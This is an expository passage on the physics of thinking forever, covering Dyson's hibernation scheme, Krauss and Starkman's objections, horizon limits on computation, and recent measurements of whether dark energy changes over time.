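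Diminishing returns matter much less when time is endless. Ord includes an extreme case in which the rate of improvement is A^(−999), so each doubling of capability makes further progress 2⁹⁹⁹ times slower. Capability then grows roughly as *t*^0.001, which still eventually passes every finite level. Capability would have a ceiling only if the rate of improvement fell to zero at some finite level, which never happens in the economists' equation. Thorstad's historical evidence is therefore much stronger against a fast explosion than against unbounded growth.

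### The energy needed to think faster

Physics limits the speed of a step more strictly than engineering does. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in 1998 that a system needs a certain minimum time to change into a clearly distinguishable state. If its average energy is E above the lowest it could have, the change takes at least *h*/4E, where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-second. A computer can therefore perform at most

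4E/*h* operations per second

Seth Lloyd applied this limit in 2000 to a computer with a mass of one kilogram. If all of its mass were available as energy, E would be mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the computer could perform a total of about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second across all its parts. The computer does not have to use up this energy, so the limit is separate from Landauer's bound on erasing bits. In two seconds it could perform about 10⁵¹ operations, and in endless time it could exceed any finite number if it could keep running.

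An accelerating machine needs at least twice as much energy each time it halves the length of a step. If the first step takes one second, the 144th halving shortens the step from 9.0 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to 4.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ second. That is below the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ second, where physicists expect current theories of space and time to fail.

Under the Margolus-Levitin limit, a computing step that lasts one Planck time requires about 3 billion joules. The whole computer can take part in the step only if light can cross it in that time, so it can be only about 10⁻³⁵ metre wide. According to general relativity, that much energy in so small a space would form a black hole. Nobody knows whether there is a shortest possible time, but no established theory describes a computer that works faster than one step per Planck time.

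If the machine has to stop accelerating there, it has completed 144 steps in almost two seconds, while an ordinary phone performs billions of operations in the same time. The infinitely many remaining steps were supposed to happen in the last 10⁻⁴³ second. The machine could continue at its top speed of about 10⁴³ steps per second, but the number of steps it had completed would still be finite at any given time.

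Adding more computers does not change this. In a finite time, a civilization can collect energy only from the region light could have crossed in that time, so its energy is finite unless the density of energy rises without limit. That could happen in a collapsing universe, and Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory depends on it. To think infinitely many thoughts without a collapse or an exotic spacetime, a mind would need endless time and enough energy to last through it.

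## Dyson's hibernating civilization

A civilization could think forever on a finite amount of energy if each thought used less than the one before and the amounts shrank fast enough. The physicist Freeman Dyson (1979) worked out how this could happen in *Time Without End*. The civilization would cool with the expanding universe, think more and more slowly, and sleep for a growing share of the time. By Dyson's calculation, it could have an unlimited number of thoughts using about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a few hours.

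Dyson assumed that the universe will expand forever at a slowing rate, and that the radiation in it will cool towards absolute zero. He also assumed that protons never decay, since otherwise all matter would eventually turn into radiation. Almost twenty years after he wrote, astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up. According to *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not* (Overbye, 2002), Dyson later agreed that life is doomed if the acceleration never ends.

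Dyson's boldest assumption was that consciousness depends on a brain's structure, not its material. Minds could then move into computers, or into clouds of dust grains that exchange electromagnetic signals. If minds instead need flesh and blood, they also need warmth and liquid water, which a galaxy can supply only for a finite time.

### Thinking more slowly in the cold

Dyson imagined copying a living creature so that every energy in the copy is λ times the original. In quantum mechanics, a system's Hamiltonian, H, determines its possible energies and how it changes over time. The copy's Hamiltonian is

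H(copy) = λ U H U⁻¹

where U matches the creature's states with those of the copy. Lower energies mean slower change, so if λ is 1/2, everything in the copy happens at half speed. Dyson's "biological scaling hypothesis" is that if the copy's surroundings are also at λ times the original temperature, the copy is alive and has the same experiences, only more slowly. He conceded that no experiment could test this, but the basic equation of quantum mechanics makes it plausible. The hypothesis does not describe what happens when an existing animal gets cold. A lizard's metabolism falls exponentially as it cools, whereas Dyson compares a series of lizards, each built for its own temperature.

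On this hypothesis, the speed of thought is proportional to the temperature T. Dyson assumed that a person at 300 kelvin has about one moment of consciousness per second. Subjective time, counted in such moments, is then

u = (1/300) ∫ T d*t*

with T in kelvin and *t* in seconds. At 3 kelvin, each moment takes 100 seconds.

The energy required depends on how much entropy each moment produces. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 kelvin, so the entropy of the surroundings rises by 200/300 joule per kelvin each second. Dividing by k ln 2 converts this to about 7 × 10²² bits. Dyson rounded the figure to 10²³ bits per moment and called it the person's complexity, Q. He took Q to be 10³³ bits for the human species. In a later critique, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman pointed out that much of a person's Q has nothing to do with thinking.

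Moments come at a rate proportional to T, and the heat released per bit is also proportional to T, as in the Landauer bound. The power a creature needs is therefore proportional to the square of its temperature:

P = k Q T² / 300

At half the temperature, a creature thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought uses half as much energy. Dyson gave an intuitive reason in an interview recorded in 1998, Web of Stories' *Survival in an older and colder universe*. Life needs signals stronger than the background noise, and there is less noise in the cold, so weaker signals are enough.

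The mind in the earlier example performs fewer operations each year, falling as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but its total number of operations grows without limit. If its speed is proportional to its temperature, its yearly energy use falls as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which adds up to about 1.64. The mind can therefore think forever on less energy than it would use in two years at its original speed.

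Over endless time, a quantity that falls as *t*^(−*s*) has a finite total if *s* is greater than 1, and an infinite total if *s* is 1 or less. If temperature falls as *t*^(−*a*), the rate of thought falls as *t*^(−*a*) and the power as *t*^(−2*a*). Any *a* above 1/2 and up to 1 therefore seems to give infinitely many thoughts on finite energy, as Freese and Kinney note in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*.

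### Why slowing down alone fails

The civilization also has to get rid of its waste heat, which in empty space means radiating it away. Dyson proved that a radiator containing N electrons can emit at most an amount of power proportional to N T³. (The familiar law that radiation goes as T⁴ applies to opaque objects. To reach Dyson's maximum, the radiator has to be thin enough for radiation to escape from every part of it.)

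When the temperature halves, the civilization produces a quarter as much heat but can radiate at most an eighth as much. Eventually it cannot cool any further. Dyson put the limit at

T ≥ (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² kelvin

For humanity, Dyson took N to be 10⁴², the number of electrons in the Earth's biosphere, which makes the minimum temperature 10⁻²¹ kelvin. At that temperature humanity would need only about 5 × 10⁻³⁵ watt. But the power could not fall further, so any finite store of energy would run out. A store of 6 × 10³⁰ joules, for example, would last about 4 × 10⁵⁷ years.

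More electrons would lower the limit, but a finite supply of matter contains a finite number of them. A lower Q would also lower it, but a civilization that kept reducing its complexity would eventually stop being intelligent.

### Why hibernation works

Dyson's solution was for the civilization to think only part of the time and radiate all of the time. While it sleeps, its metabolism practically stops, but its radiator stays warm and goes on getting rid of the heat from the last period of activity. If the civilization is awake for a fraction *w* of the time, its average power falls to *w* times the earlier figure, and the limit becomes

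T ≥ *w* × (Q/N) × 10⁻¹² kelvin

The minimum temperature now falls whenever *w* does. Suppose that temperature and waking time both fall as *t*^(−*p*). The average rate of thought then falls as *t*^(−2*p*), so the number of thoughts is infinite if *p* is at most 1/2. The average power falls as *t*^(−3*p*), so the total energy is finite if *p* is greater than 1/3. Dyson chose *p* = 3/8, which meets both conditions.

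With this choice, a civilization that starts now at 300 kelvin would develop as follows.

| Age of the universe, in multiples of its present age | Temperature | Share of time awake | Moments so far | Share of energy used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 0.3 K | one thousandth | 10²⁰ | 90% |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.0003 K | one millionth | 10²² | 99% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.0000003 K | one billionth | 10²⁴ | 99.9% |

The civilization always has enough energy left for infinitely many more thoughts. It also stays warmer than the radiation in space, which cools faster. A civilization as complex as humanity would use 6 × 10³⁷ ergs, or 6 × 10³⁰ joules, in total. The Sun radiates that much in a little over four hours, although Dyson wrote eight. He estimated that the energy in a galaxy could support a civilization about 10²⁴ times as complex.

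The number of thoughts is potentially infinite, but Q stays fixed at 10³³ bits per moment, so the civilization never becomes more capable.

### Letting the civilization grow

Dyson hoped for more than this. He compared the physical world to Gödel's inexhaustible mathematics and looked forward to "a constantly expanding domain of life, consciousness, and memory". He also expected a society's Q to rise relative to its number of electrons as the society became more sophisticated. He did not calculate whether a hibernating civilization could sustain an endless rise in Q, but his equations are enough to work it out.

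Let temperature fall as *t*^(−*a*), let the share of time awake fall as *t*^(−*g*), and let Q rise as *t*^*e*, with the number of electrons fixed. There are three conditions:

- for an infinite number of thoughts, *a* + *g* must be at most 1;
- for a finite total of energy, 2*a* + *g* − *e* must be greater than 1;
- for the radiator to keep up, *g* − *a* must be at least *e*.

The conditions on thoughts and energy together require *a* to be greater than *e*. The conditions on thoughts and heat require 2*a* + *e* to be at most 1. Both requirements can hold only if *e* is below 1/3, and for any such *e* there are values of *a* and *g* that work. Complexity can therefore grow without bound, as long as it grows more slowly than the cube root of time.

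For example, all three conditions hold when *a* = 0.35, *g* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.2, because *a* + *g* is 0.95, 2*a* + *g* − *e* is 1.1 and *g* − *a* is 0.25. The next table compares this civilization with Dyson's.

| | Dyson's example | Growing civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | falls as *t*^(−0.375) | falls as *t*^(−0.35) |
| Share of time awake | falls as *t*^(−0.375) | falls as *t*^(−0.6) |
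| Bits per moment (Q) | constant | rises as *t*^0.2 |
| Number of moments | rises as *t*^0.25 | rises as *t*^0.05 |
| Total bits processed | rises as *t*^0.25 | rises as *t*^0.25 |
| Energy needed in all | 6 × 10³⁷ ergs | 7.5 × 10³⁷ ergs |

The growing civilization needs only a quarter more energy, but it has far fewer thoughts. By the time the universe is 10²⁰ times its present age, the civilization's complexity has risen 10,000-fold and it has had about 5 × 10¹⁹ moments, compared with 10²³ in Dyson's example. Under the same three conditions, the total number of bits processed always grows more slowly than *t*^(1/3), whether or not Q rises, so any civilization that grows has to divide its processing among fewer and larger thoughts.

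This shows only that energy and heat do not rule out growth. Q measures the entropy a thought produces, so a wasteful civilization could raise it without becoming more intelligent. The scaling hypothesis also covers only slowed-down copies of something that already exists, and a civilization with a rising Q is not such a copy. Since the number of particles is fixed, each one would have to handle more and more bits per moment.

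### Memory in the angle between two stars

Dyson thought that "to be immortal with a finite memory is highly unsatisfactory", because people would eventually have to erase every trace of their origins to make room for new experiences. Digital memory cannot solve this problem, because its capacity depends on the number of atoms available to build it.

An analog memory stores information in a quantity that varies continuously, and Dyson argued that its capacity can grow even if the number of parts does not. His example is the angle between two stars. As the universe expands, someone can measure or set the angle more and more precisely, and each extra binary digit stores another bit. The number of digits grows like log *t*, where *t* is the age of the universe. If the precision improves in proportion to *t*, each doubling of *t* adds one bit.

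This growth is unbounded but very slow. By the time the universe is 10²⁰ times its present age, each angle will have gained about 66 bits, while Dyson's civilization will have had 10²³ moments of thought and had to forget almost all of them. But it need not repeat itself, because the number of possible settings of a single angle grows in proportion to *t*, faster than the number of thoughts, which grows as *t*^(1/4).

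In *Scientific Eschatology*, Noyes and Lindesay state a more general requirement, that a memory can grow forever only if the system's entropy has no upper limit. Dyson's universe meets this requirement because even a fixed amount of energy can spread out over an ever larger volume. They add that building such a memory could be daunting.

Memory therefore restricts growth more than energy does. If Q rose as *t*^0.2 while memory grew like log *t*, the civilization would have to rewrite its whole memory more and more often within each moment. If Q grew only as fast as memory, it would still grow without limit. The energy and heat conditions allow this, because log *t* eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of *t*.

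### How much energy and information anyone can collect

Krauss and Starkman disputed Dyson's conclusion twenty years later. They argued that life cannot last forever even in a universe without a cosmological constant, partly because a civilization could collect only a finite amount of energy.

*The Fate of Life in the Universe* (1999), an article in *Scientific American*, explains that when the universe doubles in size, the density of atoms falls to an eighth and the energy density of light to a sixteenth. Fetching distant matter takes fuel, because expansion slows down anything that travels through space. Gravity can bring matter in only for a while, because expansion eventually overcomes it on large scales. The one exception is a universe balanced exactly between expansion and collapse, where gravity gathers ever larger amounts of matter. But after about 10³³ years, most of that matter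 would fall into black holes, along with anyone living on it.

Krauss and Starkman also considered more exotic fuels. A black hole could sweep up an unlimited amount of radiation only if it began with more mass than the visible universe. A civilization might instead consume cosmic strings, which are hypothetical threads of concentrated energy that could stretch across space. But if a civilization can break a string to extract its energy, natural processes can break it too, and they would eventually destroy the whole network of strings.

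Even if all of this is right, it doesn't undermine Dyson's hibernation argument, because he assumed a finite store of energy from the start. Krauss and Starkman themselves calculate that the available energy could support life with a metabolism like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

Krauss and Starkman's claim that a civilization can collect only finite *information* matters more for growth. Dyson had calculated that two societies could exchange radio messages forever, and that a message sent with a given energy would carry as many bits in the far future as today. Photons of longer wavelength take less energy to send, and a receiver tuned to a narrower band catches more of them. Krauss and Starkman assume instead that a particle's chance of catching a photon levels off at low energies, so each particle will only ever receive finitely many photons. If they are right, a civilization will eventually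 stop receiving new information. Apart from chance, it will then be a closed machine, and the log *t* bound on algorithmic information will apply to it.

In *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes*, Barrow and Hervik found a source of power that Krauss and Starkman had left out. Krauss and Starkman's equations describe a universe that expands equally fast in every direction. If the universe instead expanded slightly faster in some directions than in others, a spherical flash of light would stretch into an ellipsoid that is hotter along some axes than along others. A heat engine could run on that temperature difference. The energy would come from gravitational waves that keep the expansion uneven.

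Barrow and Hervik calculate that the amount of information processed can grow without limit, however small the unevenness is at first and even if the engine becomes less efficient over time. The total grows like the logarithm of time if efficiency falls as fast as their calculation allows, and like a power of time if it falls more slowly. The universe must be infinite and open, with space curved like a saddle. It must also have no cosmological constant or other lasting source of acceleration, which would smooth out the differences too quickly.

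This would let thinking continue forever, but intelligence would not necessarily grow. Barrow and Hervik calculate the entropy produced in a region that expands with the universe, so a machine that used all of that entropy would have to spread out at the same rate. They also don't explain how the machine would store information.

### The last rung of the ladder

Krauss and Starkman's most general objection comes from quantum mechanics. A system of fixed size has separate energy levels, and it drops to a lower one whenever it gives off heat. To do this infinitely often on finite energy, it would need infinitely many levels, packed ever closer together near the lowest. They argue that no finite system has this, because there is always a gap above the lowest level. Once the system reaches that level, it can only reshuffle the data it already has. They conclude that it could have only a finite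 number of different thoughts, which it would repeat forever.

In his reply, *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson accepted this for any system of fixed size and for digital computers in general. Once the temperature is far below the gap, such a system can still store information but can no longer process it, which by his definition makes it dead. But he denied that the argument applies to analog life that grows. His example was the Black Cloud, an intelligent cloud of dust grains from Fred Hoyle's science fiction novel of the same name.

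As the cloud cools, it has to expand, because the electric and gravitational energies that hold it together are inversely proportional to distance. When it is ten times as wide, its temperature has dropped to a tenth. The gaps between the lowest energy levels of a confined particle shrink with the square of the region's width, so they have dropped to a hundredth, and the cloud is further from freezing into its lowest state. A radio signal still crosses the cloud in the same number of subjective moments, because the cloud's width and the length of a moment both grow as 1/T.

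Dyson stated that the number of quantum states available to each grain grows as the 3/2 power of the cloud's width. The number of states is proportional to the volume, which grows as the cube of the width L, times the range of momentum available in three directions, which shrinks as L^(−3/2). A cloud ten times as wide therefore has about 32 times as many states per grain, enough for five more bits each. The cloud's memory grows without bound, but again only logarithmically with its width.

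Freese and Kinney defend Dyson differently. They argue that if the horizon of the universe keeps growing, ever longer wavelengths become possible, so the system always has new, lower-energy states to fall into. They admit that this is speculative and that it isn't clear whether such a system counts as finite.

The objection therefore rules out eternal life for a computer of fixed size, but not for something that keeps expanding. Krauss told Overbye that nobody knows whether anything like the cloud could exist. Analog devices also accumulate small errors, which digital ones can remove by restoring each signal to 0 or 1. Dyson did not give a design for the cloud. He cited a theorem by Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards that certain analog devices can produce numbers no digital computer can calculate, but acknowledged that it does not prove that analog life would survive better in the cold.

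### Waste heat and alarm clocks

A further objection to hibernation itself is that a civilization will eventually lose thermal contact with its surroundings, because it will stop receiving photons from the background radiation. This is a serious problem for a computer that has to stay in equilibrium with its surroundings, but a warm radiator can emit heat into empty space without receiving any photons.

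But emission also has a limit. Dyson's formula for the maximum power fails when the wavelength of the heat radiation becomes much larger than the radiator. At 0.0000003 kelvin, the last temperature in the table for Dyson's example, the typical wavelength is about 10 kilometres. Krauss and Starkman observe that the radiator would have to keep growing as the universe expands, and they expect this to cause further difficulties. An expanding cloud might meet this requirement, but a computer of fixed size could not.

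The other objection is that something has to wake the sleepers. The scaling hypothesis also applies to an ordinary clock that runs continuously, so the clock has a minimum temperature and needs a minimum amount of power. It would eventually use up the whole store of energy. A clock that used energy only to wake the sleepers would also use up the store if every awakening took at least some fixed amount, because there must be infinitely many awakenings.

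*The Fate of Life in the Universe* describes a simple alarm clock that needs no energy to keep running. Two balls drift slowly towards each other and ring a bell when they collide. For a longer sleep, they start farther apart or move more slowly. But under the uncertainty principle, a ball's position and speed cannot both be exact, so after a long enough wait the balls may miss. For one-kilogram balls 10 centimetres across, this becomes a problem after roughly 10²⁴ years. Krauss and Starkman concede that some other clock might stay above the quantum limit forever.

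The alarm clock would also have to be extraordinarily reliable, because if it failed, nobody would be awake to repair it. If the chance of failure is one in a thousand each time, the civilization has about a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand awakenings, almost no chance of surviving ten thousand, and zero chance of surviving forever. The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the risks shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. For example, if the risk at the *n*th awakening is 1/(1,000*n*²), the chance that the alarm never fails is more than 99.8 percent.

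Backup clocks reduce the risk, but a fixed amount of matter can make only a limited number of them. Krauss and Starkman argue that with finitely many particles, the expected time before a clock or a sleeper fails catastrophically can be very long but not arbitrarily long. To escape this limit, the civilization would have to keep making its clocks more reliable without adding matter, perhaps by letting them expand as the cloud does. This objection still stands. Dyson did not address the clocks in his 2001 reply, and Krauss and Starkman knew of no mechanism that could keep waking a sleeper reliably forever on finite energy.

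## Krauss and Starkman's limit for an accelerating universe

Dyson's civilization can think forever only because its surroundings keep getting colder. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, the cooling stops at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, so erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, however long the civilization waits. The constant also limits how much energy a civilization can ever collect. In 2004, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman divided this total by the minimum energy per bit and concluded that no civilization will ever process more than 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits.

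### A horizon that stays put

Expansion dilutes matter but not a cosmological constant. Matter eventually becomes too sparse to affect the expansion, which settles at a constant rate H. Distances then double about every 12 billion years, forever.

At that stage, a galaxy at distance *d* recedes at a speed of H*d*, which equals the speed of light *c* at a distance of *c*/H. This distance is the event horizon, which Krauss and Starkman put at about 18 billion light years. It stays fixed because H is constant. Any galaxy that gravity does not hold to ours drifts outwards across the horizon and never comes back.

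Nobody on Earth would see a galaxy cross the horizon, because its light would keep arriving, ever fainter and more stretched. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in about 150 billion years, light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies will reach us stretched to more than 5,000 times its original wavelength, and that this factor will grow another 5,000 times every 150 billion years after that. After a little over two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays will have wavelengths longer than the horizon is wide. A civilization will then get no new facts from outside and must learn from whatever it has kept nearby.

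The horizon also gives off a faint heat, as Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed in 1977. Its temperature is

T = ħH / 2πk

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. At today's expansion rate this comes to about 2.8 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The background radiation from the Big Bang, now at 2.7 kelvin, will cool to that level in a little over a trillion years, but the horizon's own radiation will never cool further.

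A refrigerator could make a computer colder than its surroundings, so that erasing a bit released less heat inside it, but pumping that heat out into the warmer surroundings would take at least as much energy as the cold had saved. Each erasure therefore takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joule. Hibernation doesn't help either, since it spreads thoughts out without reducing the energy each one takes. By Dyson's formulas, a civilization as complex as humanity would cool to the horizon's temperature when the universe was about 10⁸⁵ times its present age, and would have roughly 10⁴⁰ moments of thought in all.

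### How much energy anyone can collect

That civilization started with only a few hours' worth of sunlight, but a more ambitious one could try to gather fuel from as far away as possible. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman imagine self-replicating machines that spread out in all directions at almost the speed of light. The machines turn all the matter they find into radiation, perhaps by squeezing it into tiny black holes that evaporate almost at once, and beam the radiation home. They send radiation instead of matter because the expansion of the universe would slow matter down.

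A light signal that leaves today can reach only places that are now closer than *c*/H, the distance to the horizon, even if it travels forever. To fetch energy, the machines must travel out and back within that distance, so they can go only halfway to the horizon and use only one eighth of the volume inside it.

Radiation also loses energy on the way home, because expansion stretches it. If *x* is the distance of the matter today as a fraction of the distance to the horizon, the share of its energy that arrives is

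(1 − 2*x*) / (1 − *x*)

Two thirds of the energy arrives from a quarter of the way to the horizon, one third from four tenths of the way, and none from halfway. Krauss and Starkman put the average loss at another factor of eight, so a civilization can collect 1/64 of the energy that matter inside the horizon contains today:

E = Ω c⁵ / (128 G H)

Here G is Newton's gravitational constant and Ω is matter's share of the total energy density, about 0.3. The result is 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules, as much as 2 × 10²⁰ Suns would release if their whole mass became energy.

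The factor of 1/64 seems too low. Krauss and Starkman reduce the density of matter as the machines travel outwards, but don't enlarge the region containing it to match. Counting all the matter gives a factor of about 1/22, and so about three times as much energy. They also treat the expansion as if it had already reached its final, purely exponential form, and estimate that correcting this would roughly double the energy. Neither correction matters much for a number of this size.

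Dividing the energy by the cost of an erasure gives the limit:

3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules / 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joule per bit ≈ 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits

Krauss and Starkman checked whether a civilization could do better by computing where the energy is and sending home only the answers. This avoids losing energy in transit, but each distant computer has to finish before expansion cuts it off. One that starts a tenth of the way to the horizon has about 31 billion years, and one that starts halfway has no time. Together, these computers could process only about a sixth as many bits as a central computer, which has no deadline for using its stored energy.

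The limit applies to the total number of bits processed over the whole future, so a mind can last forever but must eventually stop thinking. It assumes that processing a bit always dissipates at least the Landauer minimum of energy, but a reversible computer could avoid this for most of its steps.

### Six hundred years of Moore's law

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a computer chip was doubling every year. In later versions of Moore's law, the number, and with it computing power, doubles every 18 months to two years. Krauss and Starkman conclude that no civilization can sustain such doubling for more than 600 years.

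Doubling a single bit 399 times gives about 1.3 × 10¹²⁰ bits. This would take just under 600 years at 18 months per doubling, or about 800 years at two years per doubling.

Starting from one bit overstates the time needed to reach the limit, since computers are already far beyond that. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ bit operations per second today and doubles its speed every 18 months would pass the limit on total operations after about 485 years. Because the speed keeps doubling, a head start of more than twenty powers of ten shortens the period by only about a fifth.

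The figure also assumes that the whole energy supply is available from the start, although most of it would take billions of years to arrive. In 600 years, machines can travel at most 300 light years out and send energy back. That region contains roughly 300,000 times the mass of the Sun, and space is still at 2.7 kelvin, so each erasure takes 10³⁰ times as much energy as it will in the far future. The energy would be enough for about 2 × 10⁷⁵ erasures, which is 250 doublings from a single bit, or 375 years.

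The 600-year limit applies only to one particular rate of growth. A civilization that grew more slowly could keep improving for trillions of years, but it would still be limited to the same 10¹²⁰ bits.

### A finite number of states

Better engineering might get around an energy limit, but the horizon's entropy may impose a limit that is harder to avoid. Gibbons and Hawking found that a cosmological event horizon, like a black hole, has an entropy proportional to its area. For a horizon the size of ours, the entropy is roughly 10¹²² in units of Boltzmann's constant, over a hundred times the limit on bits processed.

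An entropy of 10¹²² would normally mean a finite number of possible states, about e^(10¹²²). Around 2000, the physicists Tom Banks and Willy Fischler proposed that these are all the states available to everything inside the horizon, including any mind.

If the conjecture is right, our whole region is a finite-state machine. No memory in it could ever hold more than about 10¹²² bits, even if computation used no energy, so a mind could not grow without limit by any measure that requires more and more memory. Nobody has proved the conjecture. It applies to the horizon of the universe an idea that physicists developed for black holes, which can be observed from outside.

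Given endless time, a system with finitely many states tends to repeat itself. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that an isolated mechanical system confined to a limited range of positions and speeds will almost always return as close as one likes to its starting state. A similar result holds in quantum mechanics for a system with finitely many states. Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind applied it to the universe in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* (2002). The region inside the horizon would return to something like its present condition after a time of the order of e^(10¹²²) years, and would keep doing so.

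In such a universe, thinking never stops permanently. Every mind that has ever lived in the region would reappear infinitely often, with long gaps between appearances. But no mind would keep its memories through the gaps, and only finitely many different thoughts would be possible, so intelligence would have no lasting growth even though the total amount of thinking would be infinite.

Dyson, Kleban and Susskind argued that if the universe kept returning by chance to states that support life, most observers would live in worlds that arose through a string of extremely improbable accidents. Very few would have an orderly history like ours, which began in a hot, smooth Big Bang. Since we observe such a history, they suspected that one of their assumptions was false, and suggested that dark energy may not be a true constant.

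Other work casts doubt on the recurrences. Naureen Goheer, Kleban and Susskind argued later in 2002 that a finite number of states conflicts with the exact symmetry of a universe that contains only a cosmological constant. They concluded that such a universe cannot last longer than its recurrence time, so it would probably decay into something else first. Kimberly Boddy, Sean Carroll and Jason Pollack (2014) argued that empty space in its settled quantum state does not change at all. In their view, its "fluctuations" describe what an instrument would register if there were one. Without an instrument, nothing happens, so no minds appear. But their argument requires an infinite number of states, so it doesn't rule out the recurrences if Banks and Fischler are right.

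### Measuring whether dark energy changes

The limit depends on the density of dark energy staying constant. Astronomers describe dark energy by *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has *w* = −1 exactly, and its density doesn't change. As space expands, the density falls if *w* is above −1 and rises if *w* is below −1. With *w* = −0.9, for example, it falls by 19 percent each time distances double.

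To look for change, researchers usually fit the formula that *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) sets out,

*w*(*a*) = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the size of the universe compared with today. The present value is *w*₀, and *w*ₐ describes how different it was in the past. A constant has *w*₀ = −1 and *w*ₐ = 0.

Most of the evidence comes from three kinds of measurement. Type Ia supernovae are exploding stars of nearly standard brightness, so their faintness shows how far away they are. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, which astronomers use as a ruler. The background radiation shows what the universe was like about 380,000 years after the Big Bang.

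Physicists measure the strength of a result in sigma and normally wait for 5 sigma before calling it a discovery. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a 3-sigma departure about once in 370 tries and a 5-sigma departure less than once in a million.

In March 2025 the DESI team presented the ruler measurements from its first three years of observations, which trace dark energy's influence over the past 11 billion years (Berkeley Lab, *New DESI Results Strengthen Hints That Dark Energy May Evolve*, 2025). The hint that dark energy may evolve had a strength of 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three supernova samples the team combined with DESI's distances and the background radiation, according to *Supernovae Unite* (2026).

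The highest figure, 4.2 sigma, came from the supernovae of the Dark Energy Survey. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026) report in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* that it fell to 3.2 sigma when researchers recalibrated the brightness measurements. Reanalyses of the other two samples gave 3.2 and 3.4 sigma. The figures also depend on the choice of background-radiation data. With the data in *SPT-3G D1* (2026), two of the three samples give less than 3 sigma.

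*Supernovae Unite* merges two of the samples into one catalogue of 2,884 supernovae. On their own, these supernovae differ from constant dark energy by 1.9 sigma. Combined with the ruler and the background radiation, they differ by 3.3 sigma, or 3.1 by a slightly different method, with *w*₀ at about −0.86 and *w*ₐ at −0.60. A Bayesian comparison, which penalizes a theory for having extra adjustable numbers, only weakly favours dark energy that changes over time.

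Most of the evidence therefore comes from a mismatch between kinds of data. If *w* is constant but can differ from −1, the supernovae and the ruler shift its estimated value in one direction and the background radiation shifts it in the other. Letting *w* vary removes the conflict, but an undetected error in one of the measurements could also explain it. A slight curvature of space would also improve the fit, at 2.6 sigma. The nearest supernovae are another weak point, because leaving out the 687 closest, about a quarter of the catalogue, shifts the estimated density of matter by about 2 sigma.

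In the Dark Energy Survey's final analysis, published in the spring of 2026, Abbott and colleagues added evidence of how matter has clumped together over time. They measured this clumping from the positions of about 9 million galaxies and from the slight distortion that gravity causes in the images of about 140 million. They then repeated the analysis, leaving out one kind of data each time.

| Data | Departure from a constant |
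|---|---|
| Dark Energy Survey alone | 2.2 sigma |
| with DESI's ruler added | 2.3 sigma |
| with the background radiation added as well | 3.0 sigma |
| all of these except supernovae | 2.6 sigma |
| all of these except the clumping of matter | 3.2 sigma |

The best fit to every combination of data has *w*₀ above −1 and *w*ₐ below zero, which means that dark energy is weakening now. This agreement makes an error in any single type of measurement a less likely explanation, but the combinations share much of their data, so they are not independent confirmations. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (2026), which uses image distortions from a Japanese survey, reaches 2.4 sigma but finds that the signal comes mainly from other researchers' distance measurements.

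Experts disagree about how to interpret DESI's result. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling she was very convinced by it. The Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou noted that the team puts the odds of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, and said he was even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. The later recalibrations have weakened the evidence for that interpretation somewhat, but have not removed it.

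A more radical claim is that the acceleration has already stopped. Junhyuk Son, Young-Wook Lee and colleagues argued in 2025 that supernovae from younger stars are fainter than astronomers had assumed, which would make distant supernovae seem farther away than they are. A rebuttal followed in June 2026, and *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) described astronomers as relieved. *Supernovae Unite* also tested one model of how the age of the stars matters and found that it hardly changed the result. Its supernovae alone show that the expansion was accelerating about 2.5 billion years ago, and the measured acceleration is about 20 times its uncertainty. Dark energy may still be weakening, but there is little reason to think that the acceleration has stopped.

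### What each future allows

Suppose first that dark energy fades so slowly that the expansion accelerates forever. Galaxies still move out of reach, so a civilization can draw on only a finite part of the universe, as Krauss and Starkman point out. But the Hubble parameter H falls, so the horizon moves outwards and its temperature drops towards zero. The civilization again has the conditions Dyson needed, a finite store of energy and a universe that never stops cooling.

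Freese and Kinney made this case in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. In their example, dark energy comes from a very slowly changing field φ and has a density proportional to φ^*n*. They found that life can last forever if *n* is below −2. This limit matches Dyson's schedule, in which temperature and waking time fall at the same rate, faster than *t*^(−1/3). The horizon's temperature falls as *t*^(−1/3) when *n* = −2 and faster when *n* is lower, for instance as *t*^(−1/2) when *n* = −4.

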